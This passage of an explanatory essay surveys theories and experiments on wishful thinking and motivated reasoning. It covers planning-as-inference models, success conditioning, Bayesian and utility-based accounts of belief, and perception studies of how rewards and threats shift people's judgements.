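Researchers have used the term "planning as inference" for several different calculations. Lázaro-Gredilla, Ku and colleagues (2024) compare these in *What type of inference is planning?* and add their own, which they argue is the right one.

| Kind of inference | What it finds | Result for the driver |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | The probability of each action, adding up all its outcomes | Doesn't pay, with probability 58% |
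| Maximum a posteriori (MAP) | The single most probable combination of actions and outcomes | Doesn't pay, and no warden comes |
| Marginal MAP | The fixed list of actions with the highest score, adding up all outcomes | Doesn't pay |
| Planning | The policy with the highest score, adding up all outcomes | Doesn't pay |

Marginal MAP and planning agree here only because the driver makes a single decision. If she could look down the street first, she should pay only if she saw a warden, but marginal MAP fixes every action in advance, so it can't use what she sees. Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues built a problem in which an agent could give up reward to reduce how much it would need to react later. Their planner didn't give up reward and earned 1, while a planner based on marginal MAP did so needlessly and earned 0.33.

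Even their version leaves the driver's parking unpaid if it uses the exponential at full strength. They control its strength with a number λ, and score an action by

$$\frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\sum_o P(o\mid a)\,e^{\lambda r(a,o)}$$

At λ = 1 this is the logarithm of the old score, and as λ approaches 0 it becomes the average reward. The driver switches to paying once λ falls below about 0.61, but her beliefs become accurate only at lower values. A planner can therefore choose correctly while its beliefs remain wishful. At λ = 0.1, for example, the driver pays, but the inference still gives a 60% chance of no warden if she doesn't pay.

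In 5,000 small artificial problems, an approximate version of their planner beat the other kinds of inference when the environment was very random. Exact MAP and marginal MAP did better when it was nearly predictable, as one would expect, because little then depends on chance and there is little room for optimism about it.

Failing to gather information may be a bigger weakness of these planners than optimism. Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues (2026), in *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?*, tested several in small grid worlds with hidden dangers, running each 1,000 times. On a frozen lake with hidden holes, adding the planning correction to marginal inference raised the success rate only from 51.9% to 54.5%, which could be chance. In a world with hidden pits and a monster, the correction raised it from 1.2% to 5.5%. Adding the terms of expected free energy that reward gathering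 information raised the two rates to 95.9% and 40.7%.

*Planning with Expected Free Energy in Learned World Models* (Nuijten and de Vries, 2026) describes an agent that has to learn its world model from scratch. While the agent plans, its beliefs about the world stay fixed, and only its beliefs about its own actions can change. Its world model changes when it retrains on what it has actually observed. Engineers have had to separate modelling from planning again to make planning as inference work, even though the approach seemed to merge the two stages.

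### When wishful beliefs do no harm

*Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) analyses agents that imitate what they did in their successful runs. Those runs contain good luck as well as good actions, and an agent that copies the actions "cannot re-create the luck". Yet Russo proves that when success is binary and the agent updates only its policy, imitating its successes never makes it less likely to succeed.

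Learning by imitating one's own successes can be very slow, however. Suppose one slot machine pays out 49.5% of the time and another 50.5%, and a player starts by choosing between them at random. Of the player's wins, 50.5% come from the better machine, so imitating them raises the chance of winning from 50% to just 50.005%. *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization* (Brun and Sun, 2026) proves that repeating this update eventually leads to the best policy that uses only actions the agent tried at the start. This player would need about 230 rounds to choose the better machine 99% of the time.

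The driver could use this method too. Suppose she pays half the time and counts a day as a success if she loses no more than 1. Paying always succeeds and not paying succeeds half the time, so two-thirds of her successes come from paying, and copying what she did on her successful days makes her pay more often. If she also used her successful days to judge the risk of being caught, she would conclude that people who don't pay never get caught. That belief is even more wishful than the 98%, but it does no harm as long as she copies only her actions.

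She does need to choose the right definition of success. If she counts only days when she loses nothing as successes, they will all be days when she didn't pay, so she will never pay again. Russo warns that a threshold like this can amplify improvement while moving the agent away from its real goal.

### Whether people lose the boundary

In the discussion of Wentworth's *Why Motivated Reasoning?*, one commenter tentatively suggests that the human brain plans by inference but doesn't reliably separate what it controls from what it doesn't. When Wentworth is playing a game at bedtime, his brain should adjust only the chance that he stays up. The commenter thinks it may also adjust the chance that he will be tired if he does. This could happen because the brain predicts both that he will keep playing and that he won't be tired tomorrow. It could reconcile the two predictions by concluding that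 staying up isn't so tiring.

Suppose going to bed has a utility of −1 because he misses some enjoyment, while staying up has a utility of 0 if he wakes up rested and −4 if he wakes up tired. If he stays up, the real chance that he wakes up tired is 80%, but inference without a boundary puts it at about 7%. His belief about staying up is badly distorted even though he will probably go to bed, which scores 0.368 against 0.215 for staying up.

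The conjecture explains wishful thinking as a by-product of planning, so the belief needn't be useful or pleasant. This helps explain gamblers, who were a problem for Wentworth's own theory, but the predicted effect is too strong. If a ticket has a one-in-a-million chance of winning and the jackpot is worth 14 units more than losing, the exponential weights make a win more likely than not, because e¹⁴ is about 1.2 million. Hardly any gambler believes that. If people do make this error, the effect must be much weaker than the formula implies, and the theory is harder to test if the strength of the effect can be set after seeing how people behave.

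It also predicts only optimism, so it can't explain the nervous flyer. Like Wentworth's theory, it has trouble with the patient's hope for a good test result, because her brain would have to label a finished test as something she can influence. Her brain might do that, but if every hopeful belief counts as a labelling mistake, the explanation becomes circular in the way Kahan warned about.

Another commenter in the same discussion doubts that a brain would have clear labels. Suppose the brain has one general system that has learned how situations, actions and results go together, and can fill in whichever part is missing. Filling in the result from the situation is prediction, and filling in the action from a desired result is planning. Filling in the *situation* from a desired result is wishful thinking, and the system would need extra training not to do it.

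### Reasoning backwards from a goal

Phil Goetz makes a related argument in *Backchaining causes wishful thinking*. To plan by *backward chaining*, a person starts from a goal, finds an action that would achieve it, then looks for what would make that action possible, and so on back to the present. Goetz thinks people infer facts with the same procedure, so adding a belief to a chain of reasoning works like adding an action to a plan.

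The procedure searches for things that would make a step possible, but not for things that would prevent it. This is usually good enough for actions. Someone who pokes a stick into a termite mound doesn't need to calculate the odds of catching termites, because they can pull the stick out and look. Beliefs rarely get such quick feedback, and many things besides the believer's own efforts determine whether they are true. A person can therefore accept each step after finding one plausible reason for it. If a conclusion depends on five independent steps, each with a probability of 0.6, the chance that all five are true is about 8%.

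Goetz's claim that believing is an action need not conflict with Pollock's regress, which applies only to a mind that *decides* what to believe. A shared search procedure needn't involve any such decision. A more serious difficulty is that working backwards doesn't have to be one-sided. A detective can start from the theory that the butler did it, ask what would have to be true, and then check the butler's alibi. The bias comes from failing to check, and Goetz's explanation for that failure is a guess about how evolution reused an old mechanism.

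### What would test these ideas

The technical papers show that a mind that plans by inference could become wishful, but they don't show that human minds plan this way. An experiment could give people the same evidence and stakes but let only half of them choose what to do, while a computer chooses for the rest. Everyone would estimate the chance of each outcome given each option. If wishful thinking comes from planning without a clear boundary, the choosers should be more optimistic, including about options they reject. If people prefer pleasant thoughts, the two groups should be about equally optimistic. The outcomes would have to depend on chance, such as a dice roll, because choosers might otherwise know something about their own skill that the computer doesn't.

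Goetz attributes the bias mainly to how people search for evidence, while the boundary conjecture holds that the brain adjusts the probabilities themselves. If Goetz is right, showing people a complete and balanced set of evidence should remove much of the bias, but if the boundary conjecture is right, the bias should remain. Goetz also writes that a planner that reasoned forwards from its situation wouldn't have the bias, though it would have far too many possibilities to search. So asking people to start from the evidence, instead of from the conclusion they hope for, should make them less wishful. Faster feedback should also help, but that would be weak support for Goetz, since feedback can correct almost any bias.

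The boundary conjecture could apply to any animal that plans by inference, so evidence from animals would also help. But a rat that takes more risks for a larger reward may have become too optimistic about its chances, or it may just want the reward more.

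## How wishes could reach beliefs

According to the boundary conjecture, wishful thinking happens because the planner adjusts probabilities it should leave alone. But a wish could also influence belief by affecting which facts come to mind.

### Searching for a justification

Kunda (1990) argued in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* that people who want to reach a conclusion try to build a case for it that would persuade a dispassionate observer. They search their memory for facts and rules that support the conclusion and accept it only if they find enough. They don't notice that the search is one-sided, so they keep an "illusion of objectivity".

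Suppose a student wants to believe that she will do well at university. Her memory holds ten past successes and ten failures. Each success multiplies the odds that she will do well by 1.5, and each failure divides them by 1.5. If she considers all twenty, they cancel out and her credence stays at 0.5. But if she recalls five successes and only two failures, the three extra successes multiply the odds by about 3.4, and her credence rises to 0.77.

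The student has applied Bayes's rule correctly to the memories she recalled, but she mistakenly treats them as a fair sample. She could correct this if she knew she had been looking for successes. So in Kunda's theory motivation enters at inquiry, even though the evidence is already in her memory.

What people can justify limits what they can believe. If the student had just one success to remember, even the most one-sided search would raise her credence only to 0.6. Kunda describes experiments in which researchers led students, most of them extraverts, to think introversion helps people succeed academically. The students then rated themselves as less extraverted than other students did, but still as extraverts. In a related study, people who had come to see introversion as desirable were quicker to recall times when they had been introverted. Recall speed is useful evidence of a biased search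 because it is harder to fake than a self-rating.

Desire may affect only which question people ask. People tend to test an idea by looking for cases that fit it, so someone who asks "Am I extraverted?" recalls more extraverted behaviour than someone who asks "Am I introverted?", whichever answer they would prefer. If desire has no other effect, a fear could bias the search as easily as a wish could. For example, a nervous flyer who asks whether the plane will crash will think of crashes. Kunda left open whether motivation does more, such as making people ask one helpful question after another until they get the answer they want.

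### Why people see lions

Kunda's theory is about what people recall and how they argue, and it doesn't explain why they almost always see an unpleasant thing when it is in front of them.

In *Motivated Reasoning As Mis-applied Reinforcement Learning*, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander infers that pleasure and pain train the parts of the brain that choose actions, but don't train perception in the same way. Someone who visits lion country and gets mauled should become less inclined to plan such trips. This is learning from reward, as when rats form habits. If the visual system learned in the same way, it would stop recognising lions because recognising one is distressing, and a lion would then eat the person.

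This protection doesn't cover the actions people take to gather evidence, because reward can influence those actions. A woman who glimpses a yellowish blob out of the corner of her eye, for example, has to turn her head to find out whether it is a lion. Most people would look, but Alexander compares her to someone who suspects he is behind on his taxes and can't bear to open his budgeting program. He could learn to believe that he had paid if reward trained all his thinking about tax, but he can learn not to check even if reward trains only a small part of it.

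So far, motivation enters only at inquiry. Alexander suspects that it goes further in politics, where people decide both which sources to read and how much an awkward fact should change their minds. If reward also trains the second decision, it affects credence directly. He offers this as speculation and asks readers for research on which parts of the brain learn from reward.

In *Highlights From The Comments On Motivated Reasoning And Reinforcement Learning*, one reader objects that a system that learns from reward compares the actions available in its current situation. When there is a lion, running away is better than staying, but people can only run from a lion if they recognise it. So reward could train people to recognise lions.

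Alexander answers with the example of a man who checks the price of his bitcoins every day but dies without ever selling them. A green upward arrow makes him feel better than a red downward one, and he never suffers a later loss that would correct him if he misread the arrows, yet he never starts to see red arrows as green. Alexander accepts that reward might still shape vision in general, if any change that made a red arrow look green would also damage the rest of the man's vision. In either case, the man's wishes can't change how he sees an individual arrow.

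Other readers point to delay. Suppose there is a 5% chance of a lion, the fear from seeing it counts as a loss of 10, and failing to see it leads to a loss of 1,000 one time in five. The average loss is then 0.5 from looking and 10 from not looking. The taxpayer's sums may be similar, but his big loss is months away, and people often give too little weight to distant losses.

Steven Byrnes also doubted that motivated reasoning needs a special explanation. In the same discussion, he suggests that the brain trains some visual attention with a separate reward signal that favours anything scary or exciting, whereas opening a letter depends on the ordinary signal, which penalises bad news. That would explain why people look at lions but leave letters from the tax office unopened.

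### What the world model learns from

Byrnes gives a fuller account in *Valence & Beliefs*. *Valence* is his term for how appealing or unappealing a thought is when a person has it. He describes two ways it affects beliefs.

In his theory, the world model learns by predicting what the senses will pick up next and correcting its errors. A man who opens his wallet hoping for cash and finds none still comes to believe that it is empty. But a person's desires again affect inquiry, by influencing what he looks at and therefore what his world model learns from. Someone who wants to believe that socialists are violent can search for news about violent socialists, read fifty stories and avoid thinking about what he is doing. His world model learns from those stories as it would from any others, and he ends up with a sincere belief.

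The same thing happens in private thought. Byrnes thinks the brain tends to keep appealing thoughts and drop unappealing ones. A woman who wants to open a coconut keeps the thought of the open coconut in mind while she considers different methods. That makes each idea she tries appealing too, so she keeps going. When she asks how a machine she has designed might fail, the thought of failure makes every step unpleasant, and she gives up at the first excuse. She therefore finds more ways for things to go right than to go wrong. Wentworth's account makes a similar prediction with two planners, but Byrnes's needs only one.

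Worry doesn't fit this pattern. A father whose daughter is late home imagines that she has been injured, then arrested, then murdered. If appealing thoughts drive the search, he should find these ideas appealing. Byrnes accepts this counterexample and attributes it to involuntary attention. A person with an itchy arm can't help thinking about it, although every thought about it is unpleasant. The brain drops each thought, but the itch is still there, so the next thought is about the itch too. Anxiety confines the father's thoughts in the same way, so he searches thoroughly for disasters he doesn't want to find.

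This theory explains worry better than theories that predict only optimism. But if one kind of attention makes people hopeful and another makes them fearful, the theory can explain almost any belief after the fact. To test it, researchers would need to identify the kind of attention independently of the belief, for example with a physical measure of anxiety.

Byrnes also has an explanation for why people don't deceive themselves about everything. Hardly anyone reasons wishfully about whether they packed an umbrella, because they get wet if they are wrong and so learn to check. A mistaken political opinion rarely has such quick consequences.

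The other way wishes could reach beliefs is through categories. Byrnes argues that the brain treats valence as a kind of sense data, like hunger or balance, and uses it to sort things into groups. Words such as "pest" and "roadblock" plainly group things that people dislike. Less obviously, someone who likes religion but dislikes Scientology may say that Scientology isn't really a religion. Here motivation affects how people represent the world, and two people could agree about everything Scientologists do but disagree about whether to call Scientology a religion.

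The choice of category can then change a credence. Suppose a man thinks that 80% of religions do their members good, but only 30% of other close-knit groups do. If he knows little else about a group, calling it a religion raises his credence that it does its members good from 30% to 80%. Valence can still be a useful clue, because good qualities often go together. For example, a company that makes excellent mufflers probably makes decent tyres.

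### Believing as a choice

In other theories, people choose their beliefs for what believing will bring them. Rigoli (2026), in *Bayes or Pascal?*, takes the idea from Blaise Pascal, who argued that believing in God is the best bet. Pascal was giving advice, but Rigoli proposes that people already form beliefs this way without knowing it.

Rigoli's model has two unconscious stages. Bayes's rule first gives each hypothesis H a posterior probability, given an observation O. The mind then scores each hypothesis A that it could accept:

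$$V(A)=\sum_H P(H\mid O)\,V(A,H)$$

V(A, H) is the value of accepting A when H is true. The hypothesis with the highest score becomes the person's conscious belief.

In Rigoli's example, motivation enters at credence. From the evidence, a person unconsciously assigns a posterior probability of 0.2 to climate change being real and 0.8 to it being a hoax. Accepting climate change is worth 10 to this person if it is real and 2 if it isn't, so accepting it scores 10 × 0.2 + 2 × 0.8 = 3.6. If accepting the hoax scores 2, the person believes in climate change, despite unconsciously estimating that the hoax is four times as likely.

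In the model, the person's confidence is the difference between the scores, 1.6. This is an odd measure, because doubling every value would double the confidence without any change in the evidence.

Pollock's regress doesn't arise in this model, because the first-stage posteriors aren't decisions. Rigoli has in effect put a small two-stage mind inside belief formation, whose planner chooses between beliefs. The distinctness claim therefore still holds in this model, but conscious beliefs are not independent of desire.

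A wish to be accurate can outweigh other motives. Suppose accepting the hoax is worth 2 whether or not it is true, and the person gets a bonus of k for accepting whichever hypothesis is true. The scores become 3.6 + 0.2k for climate change and 2 + 0.8k for the hoax, so the hoax scores higher once k is above about 2.7.

In Rigoli's model, hoping that something is true doesn't make a person more likely to believe it. If a patient would be happier with a good test result, that happiness adds the same amount to the scores for believing in a good result and believing in a bad one, because the result doesn't depend on what she believes. Only the consequences of believing matter, including any comfort the belief itself brings. Rigoli therefore predicts no general optimism. People should lean towards a belief when wrongly rejecting it would be harmful, for example by overestimating their risk of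 cancer.

As support, Rigoli cites an experiment in which people estimated the chance that a child would pick a poisonous apple in an orchard. They gave higher estimates when the child's father could put up a fence after hearing their answers. This fits the model, but people may have given a high figure as a precaution, without believing it. Motivation would then have affected the act of reporting an estimate, and nobody disputes that motivation influences action.

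The model also has to explain why someone offered a billion dollars to believe that Putin is the president of the United States couldn't do it. Rigoli's answer is that value has an upper limit, however large the payment. But a limit alone doesn't solve the problem, because the person would be paid for believing the claim even if it were false. If no value can exceed 10 and the money is worth 9, the false belief scores at least 9, however unlikely it is. The person would accept the truth only if accepting it were worth more than that. Kunda's theory explains this case more easily, since nobody could find the memories to justify such a belief.

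### The cost of changing one's mind

In Rigoli's model, a person accepts one hypothesis and rejects the others. Hyland and Albarracin (2025), in *On the Variational Costs of Changing Our Minds*, let the wish adjust all of a person's credences by degrees. Someone with prior credences p sees evidence o and moves to the credences q that maximise

$$U(q)+\alpha\sum_s q(s)\ln P(o\mid s)-\lambda\sum_s q(s)\ln\frac{q(s)}{p(s)}$$

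U is how good it is to hold those beliefs, for example because they are comforting or because friends share them. The next term measures how well the beliefs explain the evidence, and α sets how much weight that gets. The last term is the KL divergence of the new credences from the old ones, and λ sets how heavily to penalize that change. If all beliefs are equally pleasant and α and λ are both 1, the best credences are the ones Bayes's rule gives.

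If certainty that the world is in state s would be worth u(s), and partial confidence is worth a proportional amount, the solution is

$$q(s)\;\propto\;p(s)\,P(o\mid s)^{\alpha/\lambda}\,e^{\,u(s)/\lambda}$$

This is the same exponential weight that made the walker's beliefs wishful in the umbrella example, with λ in place of δ. Here it comes from a trade-off between comfort, evidence and the penalty for revising beliefs.

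Suppose a novelist has a credence of 0.3 that his manuscript is good, and being certain that it is good would be worth 1 unit of utility to him. An editor sends him a critical letter, which is twice as likely if the manuscript is bad as if it is good. By Bayes's rule, his credence should fall to about 0.18.

| Cost of revision (λ) | Weight on evidence (α) | Credence after the letter |
|---|---|---|
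| 0.1 | 1 | 90% |
| 1 | 1 | 37% |
| 10 | 1 | 31% |
| 10 | 10 | 19% |
| 1 | 10 | 0.1% |

A low penalty for revising his beliefs lets him believe what he likes rather than making him open-minded. In the top two rows, he is *more* confident after the bad news than before it. A high penalty keeps him close to his old opinion, unless he also gives the evidence a lot of weight. In the bottom row, he overreacts to the letter.

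In simulations, Hyland and Albarracin gave two agents the same prior and the same evidence but opposite wishes. The agents ended up with very different beliefs when α or λ was low. In another simulation, an agent chose which of two pieces of evidence to look at, so its wishes affected which evidence it saw as well as what it believed. These results show that the formula can produce polarisation and confirmation bias, but Hyland and Albarracin haven't yet tested it on people.

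They justify the penalty for revising beliefs partly by mental effort and partly by social risk, as when a politician breaks with the party. The formula fits social risk less well than mental effort. The KL divergence depends only on how far a credence moves, but the same change of mind could end a politician's career and do a private citizen no harm. Social risk would fit more naturally as part of U.

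The model describes a single update, and repeating it creates a problem. If the novelist's 37% became his new prior, and he thought about the manuscript again without any new evidence, the wish would count a second time and raise his credence to 61%. To prevent this, he would need to keep track of how much of his confidence came from the evidence.

### Enjoying the future in advance

In *Optimal Expectations*, the economists Brunnermeier and Parker (2005) start from the fact that people enjoy looking forward to things. Optimism makes people happier now, but acting on it leads them to make worse decisions. In the model, people have the beliefs that make them happiest on average over time, counting both anticipation and what actually happens.

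Suppose the chance of rain is 0.4, and a walker in an old coat loses 1 unit of utility by carrying an umbrella and 4 by getting wet. Carrying the umbrella is the better choice, because leaving it at home loses 1.6 on average. But if anticipated losses count as well as actual ones, a walker who plans to carry it loses 2 in total, 1 in anticipation and 1 in fact. A walker who feels sure that it won't rain leaves the umbrella at home, anticipates no loss, and loses 1.6 on average, so the false belief is better. In a silk suit, where getting wet loses 20, the false belief would lose 8 on average, and the walker is better off with a credence in rain high enough to take the umbrella. Beliefs in this model become more accurate as mistakes become more harmful.

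When a decision is a matter of degree, a little optimism nearly always does more good than harm. Someone who overestimates her chance of a bonus may spend slightly too much beforehand, but a small departure from the best level of spending does hardly any harm. Suppose that overestimating her chance by n percentage points gives her n units of pleasure, and the resulting overspending takes away 0.05n² units. One point of optimism then adds 1 unit and takes away 0.05. Ten points add 10 and take away 5, which is the largest net gain possible, and at twenty points the loss equals the gain.

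People who are too optimistic about their own prospects can seem pessimistic about the world. Brunnermeier and Parker model a market in which everyone has the same information about a risky asset that does well 75% of the time. In equilibrium, 78% of people put the chance of it doing well at 82% and buy it, while the other 22% put that chance at 38% and bet against it. Both groups are too hopeful about their own bets.

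The model is less convincing when there is nothing to decide. A patient waiting for a test result can't make a worse decision by hoping, so under the model her best belief is certainty that the news will be good, but few patients are that confident. Brunnermeier and Parker allow that other things may keep beliefs close to reality, but the basic model leaves them out.

### Feelings as evidence

In 2024, the psychologists David Melnikoff and Nina Strohminger argued that wishful thinking can be correct Bayesian reasoning. All the accounts above treat it as a departure from what the evidence supports, even if a useful one. When people adopt a goal, they start to feel differently about what they come across. These feelings are information that other people don't have, and they tend to favour conclusions that suit the goal.

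The model relies on *affective prediction errors*, the differences between how people expected to feel and how they actually feel. (It wasn't clear how closely these errors resemble the prediction errors of reward learning, as *Trial-by-trial learning signatures in self-reported affect that require introspection* (2025) notes.)

Imagine two law students who each think a defendant is as likely to be guilty as innocent. A teacher assigns one to prosecute and the other to defend. When they read the case file, the prosecutor finds that the idea of guilt feels better than she expected, and the defender finds the same about innocence. Suppose that, in their experience, an idea has felt like this 60% of the time when it was true and 40% of the time when it was false. If both apply Bayes's rule correctly, the prosecutor's credence in guilt will rise to 0.6 and the defender's will fall to 0.4, even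 though they read the same file.

But the calculation is right only if the feeling is evidence about the defendant's guilt. If arguing for the prosecution makes guilt feel right whether or not he is guilty, the feeling is not evidence, and a prosecutor who knows this should stay at 0.5. A prosecutor who doesn't know this may be reasoning well from what she knows. So Melnikoff and Strohminger's view is strongest when people are unaware of how their goals affect their feelings. Motivation then changes the evidence people have, which is closest to its role in inquiry, and doesn't affect how they form credences from that evidence.

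Borghi and Shankar (2025), in *A Comment on "Bayesianism and Wishful Thinking are Compatible"*, describe the five experiments as compelling evidence that affective prediction errors push beliefs towards what people want. They fully reproduced the analyses of the first two experiments after rewriting some of the code, but missing data or code limited how much of the rest they could reproduce. Reproducing the analyses checks the calculations but doesn't show whether people were right to trust their feelings.

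Older research also suggests that feelings influence beliefs. Kunda reports that people who freely act against their own views often change those views to match what they did, but change them less if they blame their discomfort on something else, such as a pill. Kunda, however, interprets the discomfort as a warning that something is wrong, which prompts people to search for reasons to think otherwise.

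### Whether the mind keeps an accurate estimate

If wishes bias beliefs, the mind may still hold an accurate estimate somewhere. The theories disagree about this.

| How the wish acts | Where it enters | Is there an accurate estimate as well? |
|---|---|---|
| One-sided memory search | Inquiry | No, but the neglected memories remain |
| Reward for looking away | Inquiry, perhaps credence | Not of the answer |
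| Choice of what the world model learns from | Inquiry | No |
| Valence in categories | Representation | Not needed |
| Unconscious choice of a belief | Credence | Yes, but it is unconscious |
| Comfort against the cost of revision | Credence, sometimes inquiry | Not needed |
| Optimal expectations | Credence | The person can't recover one |
| Feelings as evidence | Closest to inquiry | No, there is only one estimate |

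Looking away requires some knowledge of what there is to avoid. Alexander recalls visiting friends who sometimes leave brownies on their kitchen counter. He was on a diet, so he looked only at the edge of the counter, away from where brownies were most likely to be. He must have had a fair idea of where that was, but he didn't know whether there were any brownies.

It is less clear whether Brunnermeier and Parker's model requires a hidden estimate of the true probabilities. Some process has to take account of those probabilities to find the best false ones, and they describe it as hard-wired and unconscious. But they also suggest that people may start out optimistic and think harder when more is at stake, which wouldn't require a hidden estimate.

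One test, modelled on the devaluation experiments, would change what people want without changing their evidence. Rigoli imagines Sally, who rejects climate change because her friends ridicule people who worry about it. Suppose she moves to a town where nobody cares what she thinks. If she has an accurate unconscious estimate, her belief should change as soon as the motive disappears, just as a model-based rat stops pressing for food it no longer wants. If her friends influenced her by steering what she read, the belief should last until she reads something else. Experimenters would have to use opinions that people had never expressed, because Rigoli also allows for a penalty for publicly changing one's mind.

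Another way to test whether people have a hidden, more accurate estimate is to pay them for accuracy after they have seen the evidence. If they have one, their answers should improve without another look. But Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues (2024), in *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking*, found that higher pay reduced wishful thinking only when people could make the evidence clearer by trying harder. This suggests that pay made people examine the evidence more carefully rather than reveal an estimate they already had.

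Paying people for accuracy doesn't always correct their optimism, either. In *Hope Over Experience*, Massey and colleagues (2011) found that American football fans stayed too optimistic about their teams for a whole season, despite such rewards. Simmons and Massey (2012) point out that football is a good subject for these tests because fans can't influence the results and betting markets provide an independent estimate of which team is better. The finding doesn't refute Rigoli, though, since loyalty to a team may be worth more to a fan than the reward.

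Researchers could also measure surprise. Suppose someone sincerely believes a hypothesis but unconsciously gives it a probability of only 0.2. If the hypothesis turns out to be false, their pupils or brain activity might show less surprise than we would expect from their stated confidence. That would be good evidence of a second estimate, but it wouldn't prove that this estimate helped form the belief. A brain makes many predictions at once, and the one that produces the surprise might belong to a different system.

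## What experiments show about desire and belief

A measure of surprise might show what someone believes, but not whether a desire produced the belief. For example, the parent who was more impressed than the teacher by a school report also knew the child better, and that knowledge, rather than desire, could explain the difference.

A clean test of the independence claim needs four things. The experimenter has to assign the desire at random, so that people who want different things don't also differ in other ways. Participants need the same prior beliefs and the same evidence. They have to be rewarded for accurate answers. Finally, the experimenter needs a way to tell a changed belief from a changed report, because people sometimes say what they would like to be true without believing it.

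For example, a coin toss could decide whether a woman wins or loses £5 if a jar contains more red sweets than blue ones. The toss gives her a reason to hope for one colour but no information about the jar. If people who hope for red say "red" more often than people who hope for blue, their hopes have affected their answers. It is harder to tell whether those hopes affected what they saw, what they concluded or only what they said.

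### Seeing faces and scenes

In an experiment by Yuan Chang Leong and colleagues (2019), thirty people in a brain scanner looked at pictures that blended a face with a scene, and earned 10 cents each time they correctly said which was stronger. Before each picture, a supposed teammate bet on "face" or "scene". The participant gained 40 cents if the bet was right and lost 40 if it was wrong, whatever the participant answered. Participants knew that the teammate hadn't seen the picture, so the bet was no evidence of which image was stronger.

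People said "scene" more often when the teammate had bet on a scene. To test whether this happened only because they had read the word "scene", in other rounds an opponent placed the bet, and participants lost money if the opponent was right. In those rounds, they were less likely to give the answer the opponent had bet on. If a picture would otherwise be called a scene half the time, the teammate's bet shifted that rate to between about 46% and 54%, and the opponent's bet had a slightly larger effect in the other direction. Another 28 people showed the same pattern outside the scanner. The most biased participants tended to earn the least.

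To separate seeing from answering, Leong and colleagues used a *drift-diffusion model*, in which a person adds up noisy evidence until the total reaches one of two thresholds. If x is the running total,

$$dx = v\,dt + \sigma\,dW, \qquad x(0)=z$$

The person answers "scene" when x reaches a and "face" when it reaches 0. The drift rate v is how fast evidence for a scene builds up on average, and it is negative when the picture is mostly a face. The last term is random noise of size σ. A desire to see a scene could move the starting point z closer to a, so the person needs less evidence to answer "scene", or it could raise v, so the person takes more evidence for a scene from the same picture.

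If the picture is an even mixture, a = 2 and σ = 1, then either bias can raise the share of "scene" answers to 55%, but the two biases affect response times differently.

| | Chance of answering "scene" | Average time to answer "scene" | Average time to answer "face" |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bias (z = 1, v = 0) | 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Biased starting point (z = 1.1, v = 0) | 55% | 0.93 | 1.06 |
| Biased uptake of evidence (z = 1, v = 0.1) | 55% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

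A head start toward "scene" mainly affects quick answers and leaves slow ones almost evenly split, whereas biased uptake of evidence makes "scene" more common among both.

A model with both biases fitted the participants' answers best, though only slightly better than one with biased uptake alone. The scans also suggested two separate effects. People with a more biased starting point had more activity in the nucleus accumbens, a region involved in anticipating reward, when they gave the answer they wanted. Those with more biased uptake had more biased activity in visual areas that respond differently to faces and scenes. *A neurocomputational account of motivated seeing* reviews other evidence that motivation affects perception and action through different brain systems.

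Wolf, Lappe and Riddell (2026), in *Motivation biases behavior but not perception*, dispute this interpretation. They point out that if people became increasingly ready to answer "scene" while deciding, that would also look like biased uptake. Leong and colleagues accepted this, and relied on the scans to show that perception had changed. But Wolf and colleagues reply that where people look can also affect activity in those brain areas.

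Where people look can affect what they see. In one experiment, 24 people viewed pictures that blended a face with a house. When they had to look between the face's eyes, the two images seemed equally strong at 43% face. When they had to look at part of the house, it took 49% face. In another experiment, 60 people looked for digits hidden in visual noise at two locations, one of which usually held digits worth more money. On average, their eyes landed slightly closer to the valuable location, by 0.3 degrees of visual angle. They were also slightly better at detecting digits there, but that difference disappeared once Wolf and colleagues accounted for where people had looked.

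Someone who hopes for a face may therefore look at the eyes and get more evidence of a face. In that case desire influences her inquiry, and she may still interpret the evidence fairly. This is a plausible explanation of the 2019 results, but Wolf and colleagues haven't shown that participants in that experiment looked in different places.

Wolf and colleagues also tried to measure people's perception from their eye movements, without relying on their answers. Twenty people followed two moving dots with their eyes, one after the other, and said which was faster. Half earned 10 cents for correctly answering "the first" and 1 cent for correctly answering "the second", and the other half had the opposite payments. The payments shifted people's answers by the equivalent of about 1.75 degrees per second, but shifted the speed of their eyes by only 0.04 degrees per second. Wolf and colleagues conclude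 that motivation changed people's answers but not their perception.

This experiment isn't a clean test of wishful seeing, because one answer pays more. To earn the most, a participant should say "the first" whenever she thinks the chance that it was faster is above 1 in 11, just as the walker in a silk suit takes an umbrella even when rain is unlikely. With 20 people, the measure of eye speed is also too imprecise to rule out a change in perception about half as large as the change in answers.

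### Shocks and losses

Engelmann and colleagues avoided the problem of unequal payments in five experiments with 1,714 people. In the first, participants saw a striped patch for 0.15 seconds and said whether it leaned left or right. In some rounds, a left-leaning patch meant a one-in-three chance of an electric shock. In others, a right-leaning patch did. Each participant had rated similar shocks 7 to 9 out of 10 for pain. Their answers had no effect on the shock. The same patch was a threat in some rounds and harmless in others, so people who identified patches less accurately when they were threatening were probably engaging in wishful thinking.

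| Experiment | People | Task | Bad outcome | Accuracy on harmless patterns minus accuracy on bad ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | Tilt of one patch | Electric shock | 4.1 points |
| 2 | 221 | Tilt of one patch | Losing 10p or £5 | 16.5 points |
| 3 | 426 | Overall tilt of eight patches | Losing £1 | 4.3 points |
| 4 | 407 | Main colour of 100 dots | Losing £1 | 8.5 points |
| 5, losses | 300 | Tilt of one patch | Losing 50p | About 14 points |
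| 5, gains | 300 | Tilt of one patch | Not gaining 50p | About −5 points |

Across the first four experiments, people correctly identified 78.1% of harmless patterns but only 69.8% of bad ones. If the two were equally common, people reported the bad pattern about 46% of the time instead of 50%, which is a real but modest effect. The effect was larger when the pattern was harder to make out. In the shock experiment, the gap in accuracy was about 8 points for the hardest patches and about 2.5 points for the others.

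Raising the prize for a correct answer from €1 to €20, or from 10p to £8, did not reduce the gap. People took longer to answer and said they concentrated more when the prize was larger, but trying harder doesn't help much with a brief flash. In the dot experiment, people had up to 40 seconds and could count the dots. Among the 38% who sometimes counted, a larger prize did reduce wishful thinking. The 9% who always counted were right 88% of the time and showed no clear wishful thinking.

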